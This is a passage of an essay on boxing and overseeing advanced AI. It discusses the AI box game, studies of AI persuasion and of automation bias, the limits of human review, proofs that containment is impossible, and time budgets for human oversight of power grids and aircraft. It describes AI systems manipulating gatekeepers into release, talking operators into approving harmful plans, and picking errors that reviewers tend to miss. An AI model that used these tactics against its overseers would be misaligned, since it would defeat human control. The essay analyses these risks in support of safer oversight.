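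- The conversation lasts at least two hours, and the gatekeeper has to keep talking.
- The AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not offer the gatekeeper money or any other real reward.
- The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character.
- Only a deliberate release counts. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not.
- The gatekeeper decides alone. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player may announce that a week has passed.
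- Neither player reveals anything except the result, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky wrote these rules after his first two games, for which the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. He played the AI and won both, against gatekeepers who would have earned $10 and $20 by holding out. *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked who he became when he started to lose.

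Another player, Justin Corwin, ran 26 games. According to the entry on boxing at LessWrong, a discussion forum, Corwin's games had no time limit and he approached the gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached Yudkowsky. The entry says the two men won on "many - but not all" occasions and doesn't give the number of Corwin's wins.

Later players seem to have found winning difficult. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, the latter after an earlier loss. Tuxedage prepared a script and changed the rules so that the gatekeeper could no longer ignore the arguments or browse the web. Tuxedage then lost two more games, against the people who had bid the most to play.

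The AI box games don't give a success rate that would apply to people reviewing a real AI's output. The players volunteered, and those who won easily as gatekeepers may not have bothered to write about it. A reader made this point under *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, in which a gatekeeper called Datawitch describes giving in to a housemate after about four hours. Yudkowsky keeps his transcripts secret, so outsiders can't rule out that a gatekeeper gave in to make people take AI risk more seriously. His two losses in games with large stakes make it less likely, though, that he arranged his wins.

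The game also differs from the real situation in ways that could overstate or understate the risk. The gatekeepers knew that nothing dangerous would come out of the box, which made it easier to open. But the AI players were human and had only hours, while a real reviewer might face a more capable system every working day for years.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they are enough to refute the narrow claim he set out to test. At least a few people who felt sure they would refuse gave in, so a person's confidence that they would hold firm is poor evidence that they would make a good reviewer.

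The rules also forbid some of the best defences. A reader of *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a game the AI player lost, would respond to a real AI's proposal by thinking it over for a night and asking other intelligent people. The gatekeeper who released Tuxedage later no longer stood by the decision and described it as a passing phase. A company could require two people to agree, on separate days, before anyone connected the adviser to a network, which would probably stop many attempts at persuasion.

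With the grid adviser, though, the danger to guard against is a bad switching plan rather than release. An operator's job is to approve or decline these plans, so the adviser could most easily cause harm by getting an operator to carry out a bad one while the cabinet stays locked. Yudkowsky's game leaves this out, because under its rules the AI player does not win by getting the gatekeeper to accept the blueprint of a dangerous machine.

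### Experiments on AI persuasion

Researchers have since published controlled studies of how well real AI systems persuade people. The largest is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 British adults. Their most persuasive setup moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Extra training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue added up to 27 percent. Packing a conversation with facts and evidence worked best. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

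*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,242 participants in which people were paid for correct answers to a quiz. Some talked to a human who earned a bonus for persuading them, and others to the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, people chose it about 46 percent of the time if the persuader was the model and about 35 percent if it was a human. So people followed the model against their own financial interest, though the sums were small and many of them had no way to check a fact they didn't know.

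It is less clear how much a system gains from knowing its reader. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, such as age and education, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing more were 81 percent higher than with a human debater. Without those details, GPT-4 had no clear advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues, with far more participants, found that tailoring arguments to the person had only a small effect. Leaving the operators' names off the disc is still worth doing, since it takes no effort, but it probably wouldn't stop a persuasive system from influencing them.

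These participants were members of the public, and most had no special knowledge of the subjects they discussed. An operator has years of training and a board full of instruments, and can read a slip without replying to it. A short slip in a fixed format also has no room for the dense argument that worked best in the largest study. The experiments are a good reason to keep the adviser from conversing with operators, but they don't show how often a trained operator would approve a harmful plan.

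### Accepting advice too readily

A reviewer can also fail without any persuasion. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, and it affects experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category for how suspicious it looked. The researchers showed a category beside each image and said it came from an AI system, but they had chosen these categories themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

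| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were right only about 46 percent of the time. Otherwise, they followed the suggestion or made some other mistake. The figure is rough because there were only a few radiologists in that group.

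Training people about AI may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model, and was free to ignore the advice and look things up elsewhere. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent on their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the others.

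The experiment most like control-room work is much older. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that announced most of the events they were supposed to respond to. When the aid failed to announce one, these students responded only 59 percent of the time, although the gauges showed it plainly. Students without the aid responded 97 percent of the time. A grid operator might similarly stop checking the board for overloads that the adviser hasn't mentioned, and reading the slips more carefully wouldn't correct that.

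Relying on an AI system may also weaken the skill needed to check it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one growth in 28 percent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the share fell to 22 percent in colonoscopies done without the AI. The study was observational, so another change at the same time may explain the drop.

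The company could counter this by having the operator write down a plan before looking at the slip. The operator can then compare the two, and stays in practice. This takes longer and gives up some of the benefit of having an adviser, so the company might require it only for switching that could hurt someone.

The company could also measure how often its operators catch bad slips by mixing deliberately bad ones with the real ones. Airport security software does something similar when it inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. A supervisor would have to know which slips were planted and stop the operator before anyone switched anything. If the operators caught 90 of 100 planted slips, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between about 83 and 94 percent. A system trying to get a bad plan approved would choose a kind of error that operators tend to miss, so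 the planted slips could give the company too much confidence.

### How many answers people can review

AI systems can now produce work much faster than people used to, and reviewers have to keep up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 software developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise.

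This is encouraging, because a collapse in review should have let more bad changes through. But people reverse a change only after noticing a problem, so the measure misses flaws that nobody has found, including any that an AI system had hidden well. If output doubles and the share stays the same, the number of reversed changes also doubles. Software developers can also run automatic tests and undo most changes, which makes their work relatively easy to check and correct. The result is weak evidence about reviewers whose mistakes are hard to see or impossible to undo.

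Suppose a large company's AI system gives a thousand answers a day, and a proper review takes five minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 83 hours a day, slightly more than ten people could do in eight-hour shifts. To cover weekends and holidays, the company would have to employ about 17 reviewers. If it employed only five and they had to read everything, each answer would get less than a minute and a half.

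Now suppose that one answer in a thousand is harmful and that the reviewers catch nine in ten of those. Of the 365 harmful answers a year, about 36 get through. If the reviewers did only as well as the experienced radiologists did with wrong suggestions, almost 200 would get through.

False alarms make the job harder. If the reviewers also refuse 2 percent of the good answers, they refuse about 20 good answers a day and catch one harmful answer on most days. Only about one refusal in 23 is justified. Managers who see those figures may well ask the reviewers to be less strict.

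A second reviewer for every answer doubles the cost. How much it helps depends on whether the two people miss the same things. If each misses a share *m* of the harmful answers, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, both miss a share of *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*). With *m* = 0.1, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Share that both miss | Harmful answers a year that get through |
|---|---|---|
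| 0 (independent) | 1% | About 4 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | About 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | About 20 |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | About 36 |

Two operators' reviews are unlikely to be fully independent, because the operators usually have the same training and instruments, and the second may relax on seeing that the first has signed. Some harmful answers may also be too hard for either operator to detect, and a third and fourth reader would miss those too. The company would probably gain more by giving the two reviewers different jobs. One could run the plan through a separate power-flow program while the other calls the repair crews.

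Reviewing the grid adviser's output is much less work. Fifty slips a day take just over four hours to review carefully. But the slips don't arrive evenly. If thirty come in one hour during a storm, one operator would need two and a half hours to review them carefully, and some decisions can't wait even five minutes.

Small risks also add up over many uses. If each use carries a probability *p* of disaster, and the uses are independent, the chance of *n* uses without a disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Turchin's 1 in 10,000 per use, the control room had a 16 percent chance of a safe year. A reviewer who stops nine disasters in ten cuts the risk per use to 1 in 100,000 and raises the chance of a safe year to 83 percent. Over ten years, the chance of avoiding disaster falls back to 16 percent, so the reviewer lets the company use the adviser ten times as long for the same total risk.

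Turchin also suggests using a very powerful system to turn a problem into one that a simpler program can handle. Instead of asking for fifty slips a day, the company could ask the adviser once for an ordinary program that plans routine switching. Engineers could then spend months testing that program and reading its code, far longer than they could spend checking a slip. But if they missed a flaw, the program would make the same mistake whenever the same conditions came up.

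## Whether containment can be proved impossible

People overlook flaws, so a company might prefer a program that judges an AI system's behaviour and never makes a mistake. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) prove in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no such program can exist, and conclude that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. After a journal published the paper in 2021, the argument reached the public under headlines such as the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The proof is sound, but it establishes much less than the headline suggests.

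### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually stops. Suppose one program tries positive whole numbers until it finds three for which *a*² + *b*² = *c*². It soon halts, at 3, 4 and 5. A second program looks for three for which *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ and runs forever, because no such numbers exist. Mathematicians had to prove this, because even after watching a billion attempts fail, nobody could rule out that the next one would succeed.

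In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. If there were such a procedure, someone could use it to write a program called Contrary, which reads the text of any program and works out whether that program would halt if given its own text. Contrary then runs forever if the program would halt, and halts if it wouldn't. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if the procedure predicts that it will halt, and halts if the prediction is that it will run forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so the procedure can't exist.

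### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligence as a program *R* that receives the state of the world, *D*, as its input. They then imagine a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), that determines whether running *R* on *D* would harm people. Their argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that Harm always finishes and is always right, for every program and every input.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Running *T* on *I* harms nobody, because *T* is isolated from the outside world.
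3. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then does something harmful, such as cutting the power to a hospital.
4. The new program reaches the harmful step only if *T* halts. It therefore harms people if *T* halts on *I*, and otherwise doesn't.
5. Apply Harm to the new program. The result reveals whether *T* halts on *I*.
6. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm can't exist.

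"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained: Lessons from Computability Theory" assumes that a superintelligence can run any program a computer can run, and that at least one operation available to it harms people. The paper calls such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. That strategy would need a procedure that decides whether any given program will harm people. The paper proves that no such procedure can exist, and concludes that no program can solve the containment problem.

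The proof rules out only a perfect screening program. It gives no reason to think that a locked room with no network connection would fail, because isolating a system this way doesn't require predicting anything. The proof even relies on isolation in Step 2, which treats a computation cut off from the world as harmless. In the journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues first suppose that people can contain the system perfectly, then ask whether experts could verify that it was safe to let out. The grid company doesn't face that question, because it never intends to release its adviser.

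### Particular programs and cautious checkers

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, accepts that no procedure can judge every program, but points out that developers need to judge only the programs they build. Some programs are easy to predict, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

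CSER traces the core of the argument to a more general result that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly sort every program into one group or the other. Whether a program ever prints a question mark is undecidable in the same sense as whether it harms people. The theorem therefore can't show that AI is any harder to check than other software.

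Particular programs can still be very hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of the "busy beaver", the program that writes the most symbols before halting among very simple programs of a given size. The best one known with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps. About 40 others of that size seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and confirmed the record with a computer-checked proof. People can sometimes work out whether a particular program halts, but even tiny programs may take decades of work.

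CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, since engineers could build one that can't. The grid adviser is limited in this way, because it can only compute one page of text. The objection is less convincing for today's agents, many of which write and run programs as part of their ordinary work.

The grid company could also accept a checker that sometimes refuses safe plans but never passes harmful ones. It might pass a switching plan only if a separate calculation kept every line within its limits and the plan closed no breakers. The theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, though it would refuse many good plans. A checker that refused everything would never pass a harmful plan either, but it would be useless, so a checker's value depends on how many useful plans it can pass.

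The 2016 preprint doesn't discuss such compromises. In the 2021 version, Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible, but write that even the best case leaves "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The theorem is consistent with all of those errors being refusals of harmless plans.

### Finite memory and limited time

Turing's proof is about machines with unlimited memory. A real computer with *M* bits of memory has only 2^*M* possible states, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. If it receives no new input and makes no random choices, each state determines the next. Within 2^*M* steps it must either halt or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same cycle forever. So anyone could find out whether a program on such a computer halts by running it for long enough.

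Checking every possible state is impractical even for a small computer. The 64 KiB memory of a Commodore 64 holds 524,288 bits, so it has 2^524,288 possible states, a number with 157,827 digits. A machine that had checked 10¹⁷ states a second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10³⁴, a number with 35 digits.

Melo and colleagues suggest aiming for a check that takes about 2⁸⁰ steps. At 10¹⁷ steps a second, the check would take about 140 days. But a memory with 2⁸⁰ states holds only 80 bits, enough for ten letters.

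A cap on running time is much simpler. A language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token (a word or part of a word), and developers already limit how many tokens it can produce. Melo and colleagues warn that an agent can still run indefinitely, because an outside program can keep calling the model. A limit that covers the whole run fixes this. The grid adviser must stop after one page, so it always halts.

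The construction in the proof also fails under a time cap, because the checker can run *T* for the time allowed to learn whether it finishes. This may take as long as the original run, but that doesn't matter for an adviser whose output goes to a printer. The company can run the adviser and read the slip before anyone acts on it, so nobody has to predict what it will print.

The cap ensures that the computation stops, but not that its text is harmless, because harm depends on what readers do with the text. A slip that recommends closing a breaker may be harmless in the morning and deadly once a repair crew starts work on the line. To judge the slip, a program would have to predict what the operator and crew will do and how the grid will respond. Alfonseca and colleagues include the state of the world in *D*, but the company can't put all of that on a disc, and a faster checker would still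 lack the missing information.

Melo and colleagues propose a filter, which they call a judge function, that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe default, so everything that gets through satisfies the judge. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge. The title of the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), overstates the result because, as they also acknowledge, a system that always halts can still give harmful advice. Halting only makes it possible, in principle, to test the system against a written rule.

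### Systems that change themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) tries to answer the reply about finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search could check one fixed finite system, although in the worst case it would take impractically long. But a theorem that the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no procedure can decide, for every safety rule, whether it holds on all possible finite machines.

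Gumbau Mezquita thinks the wider guarantee is necessary because an AGI might rewrite itself into any of those configurations. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, no procedure can always tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. It concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe. A second AGI supervising the first wouldn't help, because the second would need a supervisor too.

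A proof that no method works for every self-modifying system doesn't rule out a guarantee for a particular one, so the conclusion about lasting certificates also goes too far. Suppose the adviser rewrote its own planning method every night but couldn't alter the printer program, which stops after one page. No later version could print two pages, and engineers could prove this without knowing anything about the new planning method. Their proof wouldn't guarantee that the advice would remain good.

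Gumbau Mezquita partly agrees when discussing containment, describing boxing as a measure that gives up some of a system's generality for safety. The discussion also stresses that a system nobody can verify may still be safe. For the grid company, this means keeping the weights fixed and repeating its checks whenever a technician loads new ones.

### A box that nothing leaks from

David Chalmers argues, without relying on computability theory, that a truly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless. He considers an ideal arrangement in which developers create AI systems inside a simulated world and let nothing out. For the systems to be useful or even interesting, they must have some effect on people. People must at least observe them, and observation lets information out.

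This is a convincing argument against sealing a system completely, but it doesn't show that every leak is dangerous. An adviser that can only pick from the list of eight checked switching plans still lets information out, but every choice it can make may be safe.

Chalmers therefore adds that a superintelligence that could talk to people would persuade them to release it. Even one that never spoke to anyone could learn human psychology from books, then behave in a way that would persuade the people watching to let it out. Developers would have to keep out information about people, and a clever enough system might still learn something about its designers from how they built its world. He concludes that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would.

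That second part is a forecast that depends on how far an AI can persuade people who take precautions. Chalmers himself thinks imperfect confinement is worth using, especially for earlier and weaker systems, and that it is almost certainly safer than giving an AI a body.

Chalmers also disagrees with Yampolskiy, who took up the leakproofing problem and concluded that people should never let an AI out of its box. Chalmers expects that somebody will eventually build an unconfined system anyway, and thinks it would be better if the first one were benign.

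### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy (2020) later argued in *On Controllability of AI* that no method can fully control advanced AI, whether by restricting the system's surroundings or by shaping its goals. The paper focuses on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He regards containment and similar restrictions as temporary measures at best.

The published version, Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when a passenger tells it to stop:

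- Under explicit control, it stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It takes the passenger to a gym, because exercise would be good for them.

The passenger has the most control in the first case, but may die because the car obeys. In the last case the car decides everything, and the passenger must hope it has good values. Yampolskiy argues that the two intermediate cases trade some safety for some control without guaranteeing either.

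He also gives a short proof that explicit control can never be complete. Suppose someone orders the system, "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed. This shows that no machine can carry out every order a person can put into words. But the proof is little evidence of danger, because the grid adviser could respond to the same order by printing a blank slip.

Another part of the case is Yampolskiy's (2020) argument, in *Unpredictability of Artificial Intelligence*, that people can't predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than they are, even if they know its goals. This is a serious problem for a reviewer who has to foresee the effects of an unfamiliar plan, but it matters less when the system has few options. For example, the operators needn't predict which of the eight plans the adviser will choose if all eight are acceptable.

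The trade-off between safety and control is the strongest part of Yampolskiy's case. A text-only system leaves the decision to a person, who may be careless or malicious, and a stronger box doesn't remove that risk. But his proofs set a standard of 100 percent certainty, which people don't demand of bridges or medicines. He also accepts that a system with some capability given up could be very useful and carry only limited risk, which is close to what supporters of containment want.

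### Lowering the risk

Imperfect containment can still be worth having. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes question-answering systems as "not particularly safe" but strictly safer than general ones, and notes that people can add further precautions. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people already run billions of programs on connected computers with no formal guarantee of safety.

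This answers the critics only to the extent that people can recover from a failure. If containment cuts blackouts caused by bad advice from ten a decade to one, it is clearly worthwhile, because the region can restore power each time. But if nobody could reverse an escape, a single one would make the failure permanent.

Yampolskiy writes that for existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". He is right that a small yearly risk can add up to a large one, but this doesn't make all levels of risk equally bad. If containment lowered the yearly chance of an irreversible escape from 50 percent to 10 percent, the total risk would reach 50 percent after about six and a half years instead of one. People could use the extra time to find a better safeguard.

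## Where a person is too slow to review

A reviewer can lower the risk only if there is time to review. An operator may have twenty minutes to fix an overload on a power line, but equipment must cut off a short circuit on the same line in less than a tenth of a second.

### The time budget

A time budget compares how long people have before harm occurs with how long they need to get an answer and act on it. A person can review an action only if

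*H* > *n* + *a* + *r* + *x*

where *H* is the time from the start of the problem until nobody can prevent the harm. The other letters are the times needed for each step:

- *n*: noticing the problem and asking the system about it
- *a*: waiting for the system's answer
- *r*: reading the answer, checking it and deciding
- *x*: carrying out the decision, including the time the equipment takes to respond

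Suppose a grid operator needs a minute to notice an overload, load the disc and type a question. The AI adviser releases its written answer exactly two minutes later, a fixed delay meant to keep its response time from carrying information. A careful review takes five minutes and the switching takes one, for a total of nine. If the line will overheat in twenty minutes, the operator has eleven to spare.

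If the line will overheat in six minutes, the operator can't do all this in time. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the human steps alone take seven minutes. If a speed cap stretched the adviser's answer to ten minutes, the total would rise to seventeen. So a cap meant to stop the system from outpacing people also uses up time they could spend checking its answers. Each unread slip ahead of the urgent one adds another five minutes.

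The budget also separates three ways of dividing work between people and machines. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, define them mainly by who acts and how much time there is:

| Arrangement | What the person does | What has to fit into the time available |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves each action | The whole budget, before every action |
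| Human on the loop | Supervises, and can interrupt | Noticing that something is wrong and stopping it before the harm is serious |
| Human out of the loop | Takes no part while the system runs | Nothing |

They think approval suits decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a flight path, and supervision suits decisions that people can't make fast enough. One power grid may need all three. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, would let machines balance load within milliseconds without approval, but would require a person to approve restoring service after an outage, when a mistake could do major harm.

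### Systems that leave time for review

The grid adviser resembles a prototype that Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) describe in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*. They trained an AI agent to run a simulated grid of 118 substations by itself, then gave a human operator the final decision on switching. When a line is about to exceed its limit, the agent searches for remedies and shows the operator a ranked list. The operator can test each remedy in a power-flow simulation before confirming one for the software to carry out.

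The agent produces its recommendations in under three seconds. Fuxjäger and colleagues say operators have between a few minutes and several hours to fix a problem. Even in a three-minute emergency, the operator would still have about 98 percent of the time to review the recommendations. But the researchers timed only the agent, and an operator may well need more than three minutes to check an unfamiliar plan.

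The researchers tested the agent's switching plans on days when the wind differed from the forecast, for example with 25 percent more wind power in one half of the grid and 25 percent less in the other. More than three quarters of the actions still left the lines less overloaded than doing nothing would have. But a small share made the overloads so much worse that the researchers call the results potentially disastrous. An operator with several minutes could test a plan against a few different forecasts and reject one that worked only if the original forecast was right.

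The confirm button in this prototype is connected to the switching, so the prototype isn't text-only. Without the confirmation step, the agent would control the switching directly, as it was trained to do.

The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California has something closer to a text-only system. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) describes Neutron Enterprise, a tool that helps staff search and summarise technical documents. It runs at the plant on eight NVIDIA H100 chips, so it is roughly eight times as fast as the grid adviser's cabinet. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, had it installed without cloud access to keep internal documents on site. It could still be connected to an office network, so it is not necessarily air-gapped.

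Workers here have plenty of time to review the tool's output. Utility Dive reported that looking into an operational issue could take "hours or days of work" in the plant's records, and the company estimated that its staff spent about 15,000 hours a year on such searches. A worker who doubts a summary can open the original document, which the tool can't alter. If a search fails, the worker can search the old way. Trey Lauderdale, whose company makes the tool, told The Markup there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running a nuclear plant at that point.

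### Short circuits and data centres

Protective relays take the fastest actions on a power grid. These devices measure current and voltage and open a circuit breaker when the readings cross a set limit. They follow fixed rules and don't need AI.

On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line in the eastern United States. The line's equipment automatically tried to reconnect it several times, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. According to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the protection system cleared each one in 42 to 66 milliseconds. A person takes about 200 milliseconds to press a button when a light comes on, so each short circuit was over before anyone could have reacted, let alone read a recommendation from an AI system.

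The relays worked properly, but the nearby data centres had their own automatic protection, which in many of them switched to backup power after the third voltage dip within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at once. These data centres stayed off the grid for hours because somebody had to reconnect them by hand. In all, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, none of it disconnected by the utilities' equipment. The voltage rose to 7 percent above its nominal level. Operators had time to bring it back down by switching off equipment that supports the voltage, but they had not had time to intervene in any of the earlier steps.

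A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 megawatts of demand in Virginia moved to backup power after a fault on one line. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and other Mid-Atlantic states, describes the sequence in *July 22 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026). The protection system cleared the fault without relay errors, but the first data centres to disconnect raised the voltage, which made others disconnect too. "We feel they are disconnecting too early," said Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee.

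In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, blames a lack of coordination. Savalia argues that no individual setting was wrong, but builders had copied the same designs from site to site, so the sites all disconnected together. US regulators have told NERC to propose standards for such loads by the end of December 2026.

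Neither event caused a blackout, but both show a risk of automatic action. Each device did what its owner had set it to do, and the problem came from how the devices' actions combined. Nobody could have reviewed that combination as it happened, so engineers would have had to compare the data centres' settings with the line's reconnection sequence beforehand.

### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 after a rise in voltage that operators were too slow to correct. The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the full findings. (ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's grid operators.)

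| Time | Seconds elapsed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | 0 | Voltages start to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | 57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 76 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 77 to 78 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | 79 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
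| 12:33:21 | 81 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | 84 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

Each loss of generation pushed the voltage higher and caused the next one. Spain had shunt reactors that could have helped, since they lower the voltage when connected. But operators had to switch them by hand, and had disconnected some a few minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected. The operators had no time to decide on the rest and connect them, and the expert panel recommended automatic control.

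The system collapsed 27 seconds after the first transformer disconnected, so the grid adviser's nine-minute budget would have been too long, as would a one-minute budget that began at that disconnection.

Automatic equipment also made the blackout worse. Some generators had protection set to disconnect them at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some disconnected instantly when a short delay might have let the spike pass. Emergency plans in both countries automatically cut off customers as intended, but those plans were designed mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency, and couldn't stop a collapse driven by high voltage. The panel's findings therefore support faster automatic control of the reactors, but not the assumption that a machine will act correctly because it is fast.

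People might have had time to help earlier. Between 12:03 and 12:22, Spanish and French operators dealt with two episodes of power swinging back and forth across the grid. Their measures worked but also raised the voltage. About ten minutes then remained before the final rise began, just enough for the adviser's nine-minute budget. But the adviser would have had to predict a type of blackout that Europe had never experienced, and an operator would have had to believe the warning.

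How soon harm occurs also depends on how close to its limits people run a system. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt lines below 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed up to 435. The rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so a small rise could disconnect them. A wider margin would have given the operators more time.

Operators can also have enough time to act but not know that they need to. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* recounts how, in August 2003, three high-voltage lines in Ohio failed after touching trees. The first failed about an hour before the cascade that blacked out parts of eight states and Ontario. An hour is plenty for a review, but operators at the utility FirstEnergy "took no action" because a broken alarm had left them unaware of the failures.

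### Collision avoidance in aircraft

Pilots can also have very little time to react. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which uses no machine learning, takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. Hobbs and Li report that it had been credited with saving 13 pilots since the US Air Force began fitting it in 2014.

Its designers made the system wait until after a human pilot would have pulled up, so it acts only once the pilot has missed the chance. The delay keeps it from interfering with deliberate low flying. That matters because pilots can turn the system off, and in one study that Hobbs and Li cite, a pilot thought that a single mistake by the system would probably make them do so. The same approach would suit many emergencies where one simple action is nearly always right, but not those where the right action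 depends on facts that the machine can't sense, such as whether a repair crew is on the line.

Airliners carry a different system, TCAS, which warns of possible collisions with other aircraft. It tells the pilots to climb or descend, usually between 15 and 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. Pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within about five seconds. TCAS gives its advice in words and doesn't touch the controls, but five seconds isn't long enough for the pilots to check the advice.

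Checking a TCAS instruction can even be dangerous, because the systems on two aircraft coordinate which should climb and which should descend. In July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend just before their TCAS issued an instruction to climb. They kept descending, as did the cargo jet, whose crew was following its own TCAS instruction. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS instruction to manoeuvre, killing all 71 people on board.

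International rules now tell pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system TCAS even if a controller contradicts it. In 2009 European regulators approved an Airbus autopilot that flies the avoidance manoeuvre itself. This removed little human judgment, because a pilot who must obey within five seconds mainly carries out the system's instructions. TCAS uses fixed rules that engineers had decades to study, and nobody has comparable grounds for obeying a general AI model that quickly.

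### Air defence

A missile battery may have a minute or less to respond to an incoming missile, so the US Patriot system can select and engage targets automatically. It can also wait for an operator to approve each launch. Its software classifies targets by rules about speed, height and flight path, without machine learning.

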